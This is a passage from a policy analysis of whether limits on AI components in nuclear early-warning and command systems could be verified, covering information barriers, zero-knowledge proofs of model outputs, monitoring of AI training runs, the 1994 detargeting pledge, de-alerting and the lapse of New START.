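The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. In June 2009, they held an exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and the United Kingdom playing a non-nuclear inspector. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), the exercise was the first field test of the barrier technology and used two prototypes that the countries had designed jointly. The prototypes checked for radioactive cobalt, which stood in for the material of a real warhead.

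A later version compared the amounts of two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, and showed only whether the ratio was above an agreed threshold. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom describe tests in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of hundreds of grams, and further tests in 2014 after the team had improved the analysis. By then the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries had not settled how to interpret a pass or a fail in the field, where inspectors don't know what the object contains.

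Another exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, showed how much inspectors need to know before they can use such a device. This time Norway was the inspector. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and described the storage facility so ambiguously that the inspectors misunderstood its purpose. The inspectors couldn't identify routes someone might use to remove nuclear material. The hosts also wouldn't explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal on it would work or whether the host could fool a radiation detector. The inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy.

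The two countries are allies, and the building was not used for real warhead dismantlement. Inspectors at an adversary's warning centre would probably learn less.

A neutral organisation could also act as an information barrier by examining everything and reporting only whether the state complies. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could avoid the conflict in principle, but each side would have to believe that the organisation was impartial and free of the other side's spies. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

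### Old processors that both sides can examine

Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after some thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both hosts and inspectors. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. One American prototype used five computers, another ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's own first attempt ran Linux. A manufacturer could hide unwanted circuits among the billions of transistors in a modern processor.

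They based their next barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. The chip's designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection device that nobody had yet specified. The processor is also so slow that it leaves little room for hidden software.

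The device compares an object's gamma rays with those of a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from the host's missiles. It sorts 262,144 detections into 12 energy bands and calculates how far the two sets of counts differ:

```
χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² / T
```

M is the count for the object, and T is the count for the reference. If the reference has 20,000 detections in a band and the object has 20,400, that band adds 8 to the total. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit. A measurement takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser found that the Apple recorded radiation essentially as well as a modern detector.

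Kütt and Glaser tested the machine with small laboratory sources, some of them in a mock-up warhead. Two states would still have to agree on how much a measurement may differ from the secret reference measurement, and they would have to store that reference safely. The detector's high-voltage supply is a modern part, although Kütt and Glaser say simpler parts could replace it. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the machine's chip is a 6502. This is much easier than checking a modern processor, because the 6502's circuits are visible under an ordinary microscope.

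A similar barrier could test software, though no state is known to have tried this with a warning system. The host would load its secret detector into the device, which would run it on every input that lacks radar confirmation and show a green light if the alarm never sounded. By a rough estimate, an Apple IIe would need a minute or two to try all 1,048,576 of these inputs on the four-line rule, and a few hours for the sixteen-parameter network. The large image classifier would not fit, because its 138 million parameters would need about 2,000 times the machine's memory.

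The host can't stop plutonium from emitting gamma rays, but a file has no such physical signature, so the host could load a harmless detector for the test and use a different one in service. The barrier would therefore also have to display a hash of the file combined with a secret random number, so that inspectors could check for the same file on the warning computers.

Even a red or green light can reveal the detector's thresholds if inspectors choose the questions. Suppose they could ask whether the detector raises an alarm for a long-lasting, radar-confirmed source of any intensity they name. They try 512 and get no alarm, then 768 and get one, then 640, halving the range each time. Ten questions are enough to find the intensity threshold of 600, and another ten would find the duration threshold. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the questions beforehand.

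### Proving an output without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof would let the host convince inspectors that the model gave a particular answer while keeping the model on its own computers. The host first commits to the model by hashing the parameters together with a long random number and giving inspectors the hash. It then runs the model on an agreed input and proves that the answer came from the committed parameters.

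To do this, the host writes out the computation as a long list of equations. Each addition or multiplication in the network gives one equation. A hidden unit, which outputs h = max(0, z), needs three conditions:

```
h ≥ 0        h − z ≥ 0        h × (h − z) = 0
```

For the refinery fire, the toy network's first hidden unit has z = −1.0 and outputs h = 0, which satisfies all three lines. If a dishonest host claimed that h was 0.2, the third line would give 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and the proof would fail.

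Inspectors can't check the equations directly without seeing the parameters, so the host encodes all the values as polynomials that are equal only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. In a typical system, the inspectors choose a point at random from about 2²⁵⁰ possibilities, and the host shows that the polynomials agree there. The chance that a false computation passes is far below one in 10⁶⁵. The host also mixes random terms into the polynomials beforehand, so that their values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the parameters.

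Proving a computation takes much longer than running it, but proving times have fallen quickly. In 2021, Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang needed 88 seconds to prove one run of a 15-million-parameter version of the VGG-16 image classifier. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported 2.2 seconds for a VGG-16 network. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a language model with roughly 120 million parameters. The teams used different hardware and models, so these times are only roughly comparable.

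The image classifiers worked on pictures only 32 pixels square, which might be enough for a detector that examines small patches around bright points. The detector wouldn't have to wait for the proofs, because the host could commit to each sensor reading as it arrived and later prove a random sample of the detector's decisions.

Each proof covers a single input. A proof that the toy network raises no alarm for a dim source without radar would be sound, but it wouldn't show how the network responds to the refinery fire. If a committed model passed thousands of random tests, with a proof for each, inspectors would know no more about its failure rate than after ordinary testing. The proofs would establish only that one unchanged model gave all the answers. They wouldn't show that the inputs came from a satellite, or that the warning centre used only this model.

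A host could also prove that a property holds for every input without revealing the component. The four-line rule can never raise an alarm without radar confirmation, whatever its two thresholds are, so a zero-knowledge proof of this could keep both numbers secret. For the toy network, the host could turn the bounds that inspectors worked out by hand into equations about the hidden parameters. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a system for proving in zero knowledge that someone has a valid proof of a theorem in the proof assistant Lean, but it could handle only some of the theorems in Lean's libraries.

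Such proofs would reveal less about how the warning system works than readable code does, but inspectors would confirm only the conditions they had thought to specify. They could miss an omission such as NORAD's failure to check outgoing messages in 1980, which someone reading the code might have noticed.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspection. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to introduce a warning for people designing ways to monitor AI. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every AI training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing.

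Better analysis helps monitors detect an undeclared run, but it also helps them learn other things from the same data. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a state could mobilise its computers in a crisis. The monitored state also has to consider what an adversary might infer from stored data with future tools, so it offers less data. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and its domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which gives the monitored state even more reason to fear spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

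Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about technology. They credit spy satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible after a similar negotiation had failed in 1964. But those satellites could count missile silos without the other side's cooperation, while Daley is mostly concerned with data the monitored state hands over. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lets a state detect cheating with less openness, but it also makes any given level of openness more dangerous. Daley gives no evidence that the danger usually grows faster than the benefit, so his argument shows only that this can happen.

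The timing of software updates can reveal weaknesses in a warning system. Suppose a treaty requires each state to register a hash whenever it updates its detector. Several new entries in the week after a rival's missile test would suggest that the detector had trouble with that missile. The state could hide this by registering a hash every month, whether or not the software had changed, and including a new random number in the hash input each time so that even an identical file produced a different hash.

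Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants experts to test how much information a method leaks when monitors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. Such a test should find, for example, that the ten questions reveal the detector's threshold. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that filterability would work across a whole monitoring regime facing a hostile state.

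Other parts of his argument depend on features of AI training that warning software lacks. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so monitors have some evidence of one even if the host restricts access. A warning centre's electricity use wouldn't show whether its detector was learned. Daley also worries that more efficient training will make a limit on computing obsolete, but this wouldn't affect a treaty that classifies components by where their logic came from.

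The secrets at stake also differ. A leak from a warning centre could show an adversary how to attack without triggering a warning, whereas a leak from a training centre might reduce a country's technical lead.

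## Whether limits on such software could be verified well enough for a treaty

Herbert Lin thinks they could not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* he argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should restrain themselves at home instead of relying on each other's promises. He gives three premises:

1. Satellites could see the submarines, silos and missile tests that earlier treaties limited, but they can't see software.
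2. Inspectors on site can't tell what a computer is doing unless they view the code actually running on it.
3. A determined state can fairly easily disguise the purpose of its code.

Satellites can't see software, but missile treaties have not relied on satellites alone for decades. No satellite can count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so New START let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. Baker notes that under several treaties the two sides declared their weapons and then checked each other's declarations on site. Satellites helped mainly by making it hard to build an undeclared silo. They would not help find an undeclared launch detector, which is the main difference between verifying limits on software and verifying limits on missiles.

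Lin's premise about running code depends on whether the host lets inspectors see the code. If it does, they have ways to match the code to the installed program. A host that refuses does so to keep the code secret. Inspectors can check a keyed switch in the firing circuit without seeing the code. The premise therefore holds for a ban on the presence of learned components, but only partly for a ban on their control of a launch.

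The Underhanded C Contest supports the premise about disguise, since its short programs hid faults that looked harmless. But Lin assumes that the host writes the code however it likes and that inspectors then have to find the trick. He would have a stronger argument if he pointed out that the host could cheat more simply by running a second detector in another building, without disguising anything.

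His conclusion seems about right for a treaty that bans learned components throughout early warning, but it is too strong for a narrow limit on what can reach the launch equipment.

### Putting the burden on the inspected state

A treaty could deal with disguise by requiring the host to show, for each listed function, why its software complies. Any program the host couldn't explain would count as non-compliant. Mittelsteadt applies this rule to closed subsystems, which his inspectors assume contain AI. Under this rule, inspectors wouldn't need to find a hidden function, and a host that wrote tangled code would only make its own compliance harder to prove.

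The rule works only for software that inspectors know about, and it would lead them to report a lot of lawful software as violations. Warning systems accumulate code over decades, and the people who wrote the oldest parts may have retired or died. Suppose inspectors examine 100 programs, two of which contain forbidden learned components. The hosts can't explain those two. They also can't explain 20 of the 98 lawful programs, mostly because the records are poor. Inspectors would report 22 violations, 20 of them false.

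Iraq shows how gaps in a country's weapons records can contribute to war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to account for its banned weapons. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it that summer, but it had no convincing records. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported the gap in January 2003 without concluding that the anthrax still existed. The American and British governments treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded that March. American investigators later found no stockpile.

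A government is unlikely to start a war over an undocumented tracking program, but a formal finding of non-compliance could end a treaty, or persuade a government in a crisis that a machine controls its rival's warnings. Drafters could reduce this danger by treating "unexplained" as a separate finding that gives the host, say, five years to replace the program, though a cheating host would get the same five years.

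How much a state would have to sacrifice to make its software verifiable depends heavily on the component. For the short programs that check launch codes, it could write new code with a proof and reveal little. Explaining how an image detector works would reveal what the satellites can see, and if the detector is a large neural network, perhaps nobody could explain it. The state might then have to go back to a simpler detector that makes more mistakes.

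### How much doubt is tolerable

Lin asks about "high-confidence verification", but American governments have usually accepted less. In the Senate's 1988 debate on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Paul Nitze argued for the standard Mittelsteadt quotes, under which inspectors need to catch only militarily significant violations, early enough to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defines the purpose of verification in nearly the same terms, and adds that the ability to detect and respond deters cheating.

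By this standard, verification is adequate even if it misses violations that make no military difference. For missiles, military significance depends roughly on how many are hidden. A few would hardly change the balance between arsenals of thousands of warheads, but several hundred might. A forbidden launch detector adds no warheads, though it may give its owner slightly faster or more reliable warning. The danger to the other state is that the detector makes a mistake and the owner launches, which would be a disaster for the owner too.

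Even slow detection of a violation would reduce this danger somewhat, because the risk builds up over time. Suppose a forbidden detector would cause a dangerous false alarm once in 20 years on average. If inspectors find it after two years, the chance that such an alarm has already happened is about 10 per cent. If they take ten years, it is about 39 per cent. Neither delay would satisfy Nitze, who was thinking of a cheater with something to gain. Finding the detector sooner helps only if the permitted one is safer, which may not be true.

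A program that can send a launch order without a leader would be far more significant, and the host could install it in minutes at the start of a crisis. Inspectors who visit once a year would discover it about six months later on average, if it was still there. Even an instant alert might not help, because the obvious response would be to put one's own missiles on higher readiness, which would make the crisis worse. Daley has a similar worry about limits on AI training, where a monitor provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model.

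How much of this doubt to accept is a political question. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which instruments have known detection limits and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. His example is a real method of hiding a nuclear test, in which the bomb is set off in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater could easily dig the cavity and contain the blast, and said that any remaining possibility of a hidden test ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be and what would happen to a state caught using it.

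Opponents of a treaty limiting warning software would probably raise the case of an undeclared detector in an intelligence agency's basement, and they could fairly say that no inspection would find it. Supporters could reply that officers would have to train with it, that some of them might talk, and that the state would gain little. Engineers could estimate the chance of discovery, but they couldn't say whether a 25 per cent chance, for example, is enough for a treaty. In the United States, the Senate would decide that by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators could block the treaty if all 100 voted.

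Whether verification is good enough would also depend on what a government gives up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union also joined, and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

### The 1994 agreement on missile targets

The United States and Russia have made a promise about the contents of their nuclear computers once before. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of their strategic missiles, so that by 30 May "those missiles will not be targeted". The clause doesn't define detargeting or mention verification.

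According to a White House statement (1994), American launch computers store several possible targets for each missile, and crews would change the daily setting so that it no longer matched a war plan. Trident and Peacekeeper missiles would hold no targeting information. The older Minuteman III must always have a target in its computer to keep its guidance aligned, so crews would aim it at the ocean. The statement reports only that Russia had told the United States its own measures were comparable.

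In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994), reporters in Moscow asked whether either side would check, and the official said there would be no verification measures. Asked whether the Russians had objected to verification measures, the official said "the issue didn't really come up".

Verification would have been very difficult anyway. A target setting is a piece of data, so an inspector would have had to read the computer's memory, which also held the real war plans. The reading would have gone out of date almost at once. The official said crews could restore targets "within a matter of minutes". Bruce Blair (1997), a former American launch officer, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* that the Russian General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds with one order over a computer network, and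 that American missiles could change targets just as quickly.

The agreement was meant to keep a missile launched by accident from hitting the other country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*. Its defenders never claimed that it would stop a deliberate attack. The official at the briefing said it strengthened the safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches, and was impressed that Russian rocket commanders had met Pentagon officials to discuss in detail how each side would carry it out. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reports that some observers called the deal "totally unverifiable" and purely symbolic, but argues that it had far-reaching implications for strategic planning. The newspaper's later article *Strategic Detargeting* concedes that outsiders couldn't confirm the new settings but still judges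 accidental nuclear war to be less likely.

Blair denied that the agreement had even this benefit for Russian missiles. By his account, they were on a "zero flight plan", and one launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. An American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean. If he was right, the agreement protected only the Russians from an accidental launch by the other side. He relied on his own research and acknowledged that nobody knew for sure what Russia had done, because the agreement had no provision for checking.

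A pledge on learned components would probably fare much as the detargeting pledges did. States can make such promises quickly because the promises require little of them and reveal nothing. The United Kingdom detargeted its missiles on its own initiative, and China and Russia signed a similar pledge in 1994, as the Federation of American Scientists records. The talks between officers may have been more valuable than the changes to the missiles' target settings.

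### Checking the missiles instead of the software

On the same day in Moscow, Ukraine's president joined Clinton and Yeltsin in signing an agreement that shows the alternative, which is to remove the warheads. Ukraine had 46 modern SS-24 missiles with ten warheads each, and agreed to remove all 460 warheads within ten months. It had already taken 120 warheads off 20 older missiles. A missile without a warhead can't destroy a city whatever is in its computer, and the warheads can't be put back in seconds.

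Several proposals would make launching slower in ways that inspectors could see, a policy known as de-alerting. In a 1997 article in *Scientific American*, Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel suggested storing some warheads apart from their missiles and blocking the ignition of others with a mechanical safety switch inside the silo. A maintenance crew would have to visit each silo in turn to undo its switch. Other analysts have suggested piling earth on the silo lids, which a satellite could photograph.

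The delay gives inspectors time to detect a violation. Suppose a state has removed the warheads from 400 missiles and has 20 crews that can each refit one missile a day, so that rearming them all would take 20 days. After two days, 40 missiles are armed, and inspectors who check ten silos at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. After four days, when 80 missiles are armed and 320 are not, the chance is about 90 per cent. Inspections can therefore meet Nitze's standard for this kind of violation, but not for a software swap.

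De-alerting would also reduce the danger from bad warning software without anyone inspecting it. If a missile takes a day to prepare, a false alarm can't cause a launch until after the warheads should have landed, and by then everyone knows whether they did. This is true whether the alarm comes from a learned detector, a rule-based one or a faulty chip. Lin similarly notes that a state without silo-based missiles wouldn't have to launch missiles on warning, so false signs of attack would be less dangerous. He leaves open whether states should give up their silos, but his premise about satellites favours limits on silos over software, because satellites can see silos.

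Governments object to de-alerting for reasons that inspections can't resolve. In a crisis, both sides might race to refit their missiles, and the side that was ahead might be tempted to strike before the other finished. The Obama administration gave this as a reason for rejecting de-alerting in 2010. Inspectors also can't visit a submarine on patrol without giving away its position. A state whose missiles are mostly in silos would have to accept that a surprise attack might destroy them, the fear that led it to adopt launch on warning.

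### What states could exchange without opening the code

Other measures don't require states to take missiles off alert or disclose their code. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, see considerable obstacles to full arms control, partly because states are still unsure how AI will help or harm them. They recommend confidence-building measures instead, such as renouncing particular uses, agreeing on safety standards, training policymakers and improving crisis communications.

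The simplest measure is a declaration, in which a state would publish a list of its warning and command functions and mark which ones use learned components. Other states couldn't check the list, but a detailed false statement is riskier than a vague promise because a defector or a leaked contract could expose it. To compile the list, each government would also have to find out what its own armed forces have installed, which may not be obvious in a network as large as the American one.

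States could also exchange records of false alarms, including the time, the kind of sensor and how long officers took to resolve each one. A modest precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects in circumstances that could create a risk of nuclear war. A regular exchange would go further by including alarms that officers dismissed quickly. NORAD held many threat conferences in 1979 and 1980, so nobody would believe a state with a large warning system if it reported no alarms. A change in the pattern of alarms might reveal a problem with a new detector, but the host would write the records and could leave out embarrassing cases. The other side could check only events that its own sensors had detected, such as a rocket body falling from orbit.

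Sharing live warning data is more promising because each state knows about its own launches. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together around the clock. The two warning systems would supply processed reports giving the time and area of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction and the expected area of impact, while the raw sensor data stayed secret. A temporary version had already operated in Colorado over the new year of 2000, in case computers failed when the date changed. The Moscow centre never opened, by most accounts because the two governments could not agree on taxes and liability for accidents, and later because their relations worsened.

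Such a centre would have been useful on 25 January 1995, when Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Norway had given notice, but it hadn't reached the warning officers. According to Blair, the alarm led to the first emergency nuclear conference in Russian history to involve the president, and officials activated the "nuclear suitcases" that Russian leaders use to authorise a launch. An American officer in the same room could have told the Russians within minutes that US satellites had detected one rocket, not an attack.

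Shared data could also serve as a crude test of the other side's warning system. If Russia correctly reported 60 American test launches in a row, the 3/n formula would put the upper bound on its miss rate for such launches at 5 per cent. But under a 1988 agreement, the two states give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile launches, so Russian officers would know when to look. The United States also could not tell from the test whether a learned component, a rule or a radar operator had produced the reports.

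Countries can conduct national fail-safe reviews without foreign cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the piece in September 2026, argues that AI undermines some assumptions of earlier reviews, such as the assumption that engineers can adequately test a system before relying on it. She wants reviewers to look beyond command systems, because AI that supports intelligence or targeting can also change what leaders believe.

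The reviewers could start from Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI. These are low stakes, similar commercial uses, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether it was right, a system that keeps working if the AI fails, and a way to limit any damage. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of them. A learned launch detector fails on stakes and time, but so does a rule-based one. Engineers could meet the criterion about failure by running the older detector alongside the learned one.

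Such reviews seem the most practical of these measures while relations are bad, because most states don't want their own missiles to fire by mistake. But they give other states almost no assurance. A rival would learn little from a review unless the state published some of it, and a state that wanted a dangerous system could ignore the findings.

### What the end of New START takes away

By late 2026, American and Russian inspectors had not carried out a New START inspection for more than six years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Until it expired in February 2026, the treaty still allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, as Straight Arrow News'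 *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes.

The lack of inspections had begun to create uncertainty before New START ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. If four years without inspections left governments unsure how many warheads were on missiles, they would be much less sure about software. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never gave Russia an answer.

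Inspections under the treaty never involved reading code, so a software inspectorate would have had to start almost from nothing even if the treaty had survived. The greater loss is the arrangements that supported inspections: the legal right to enter a base, escorts who know what to cover up, agreed rules for bringing in equipment, and a joint commission for disputes. Inspectors would need all of these before they could trace a cable in a warning centre, and the people experienced in this work are retiring or moving on.

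New talks don't appear close. In February 2026 the Kremlin reported that Russia and the United States both saw the need to start talks quickly, and their armed forces agreed to restore high-level contacts. But six months after New START ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no arms-control dialogue. No negotiations were announced at the Shenzhen summit in November either, and The Korea Times notes that China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. China has never taken part in inspections like those under New START, so negotiators of a treaty that included it would have even less experience to draw on.

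Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. States can also do some of the technical work without a treaty. Daley points to an international group of scientists that spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted their methods. He thinks AI is changing too fast to repeat such a slow process. Launch switches change much more slowly. Inspectors with New START experience would also already know how to behave in a missile silo.
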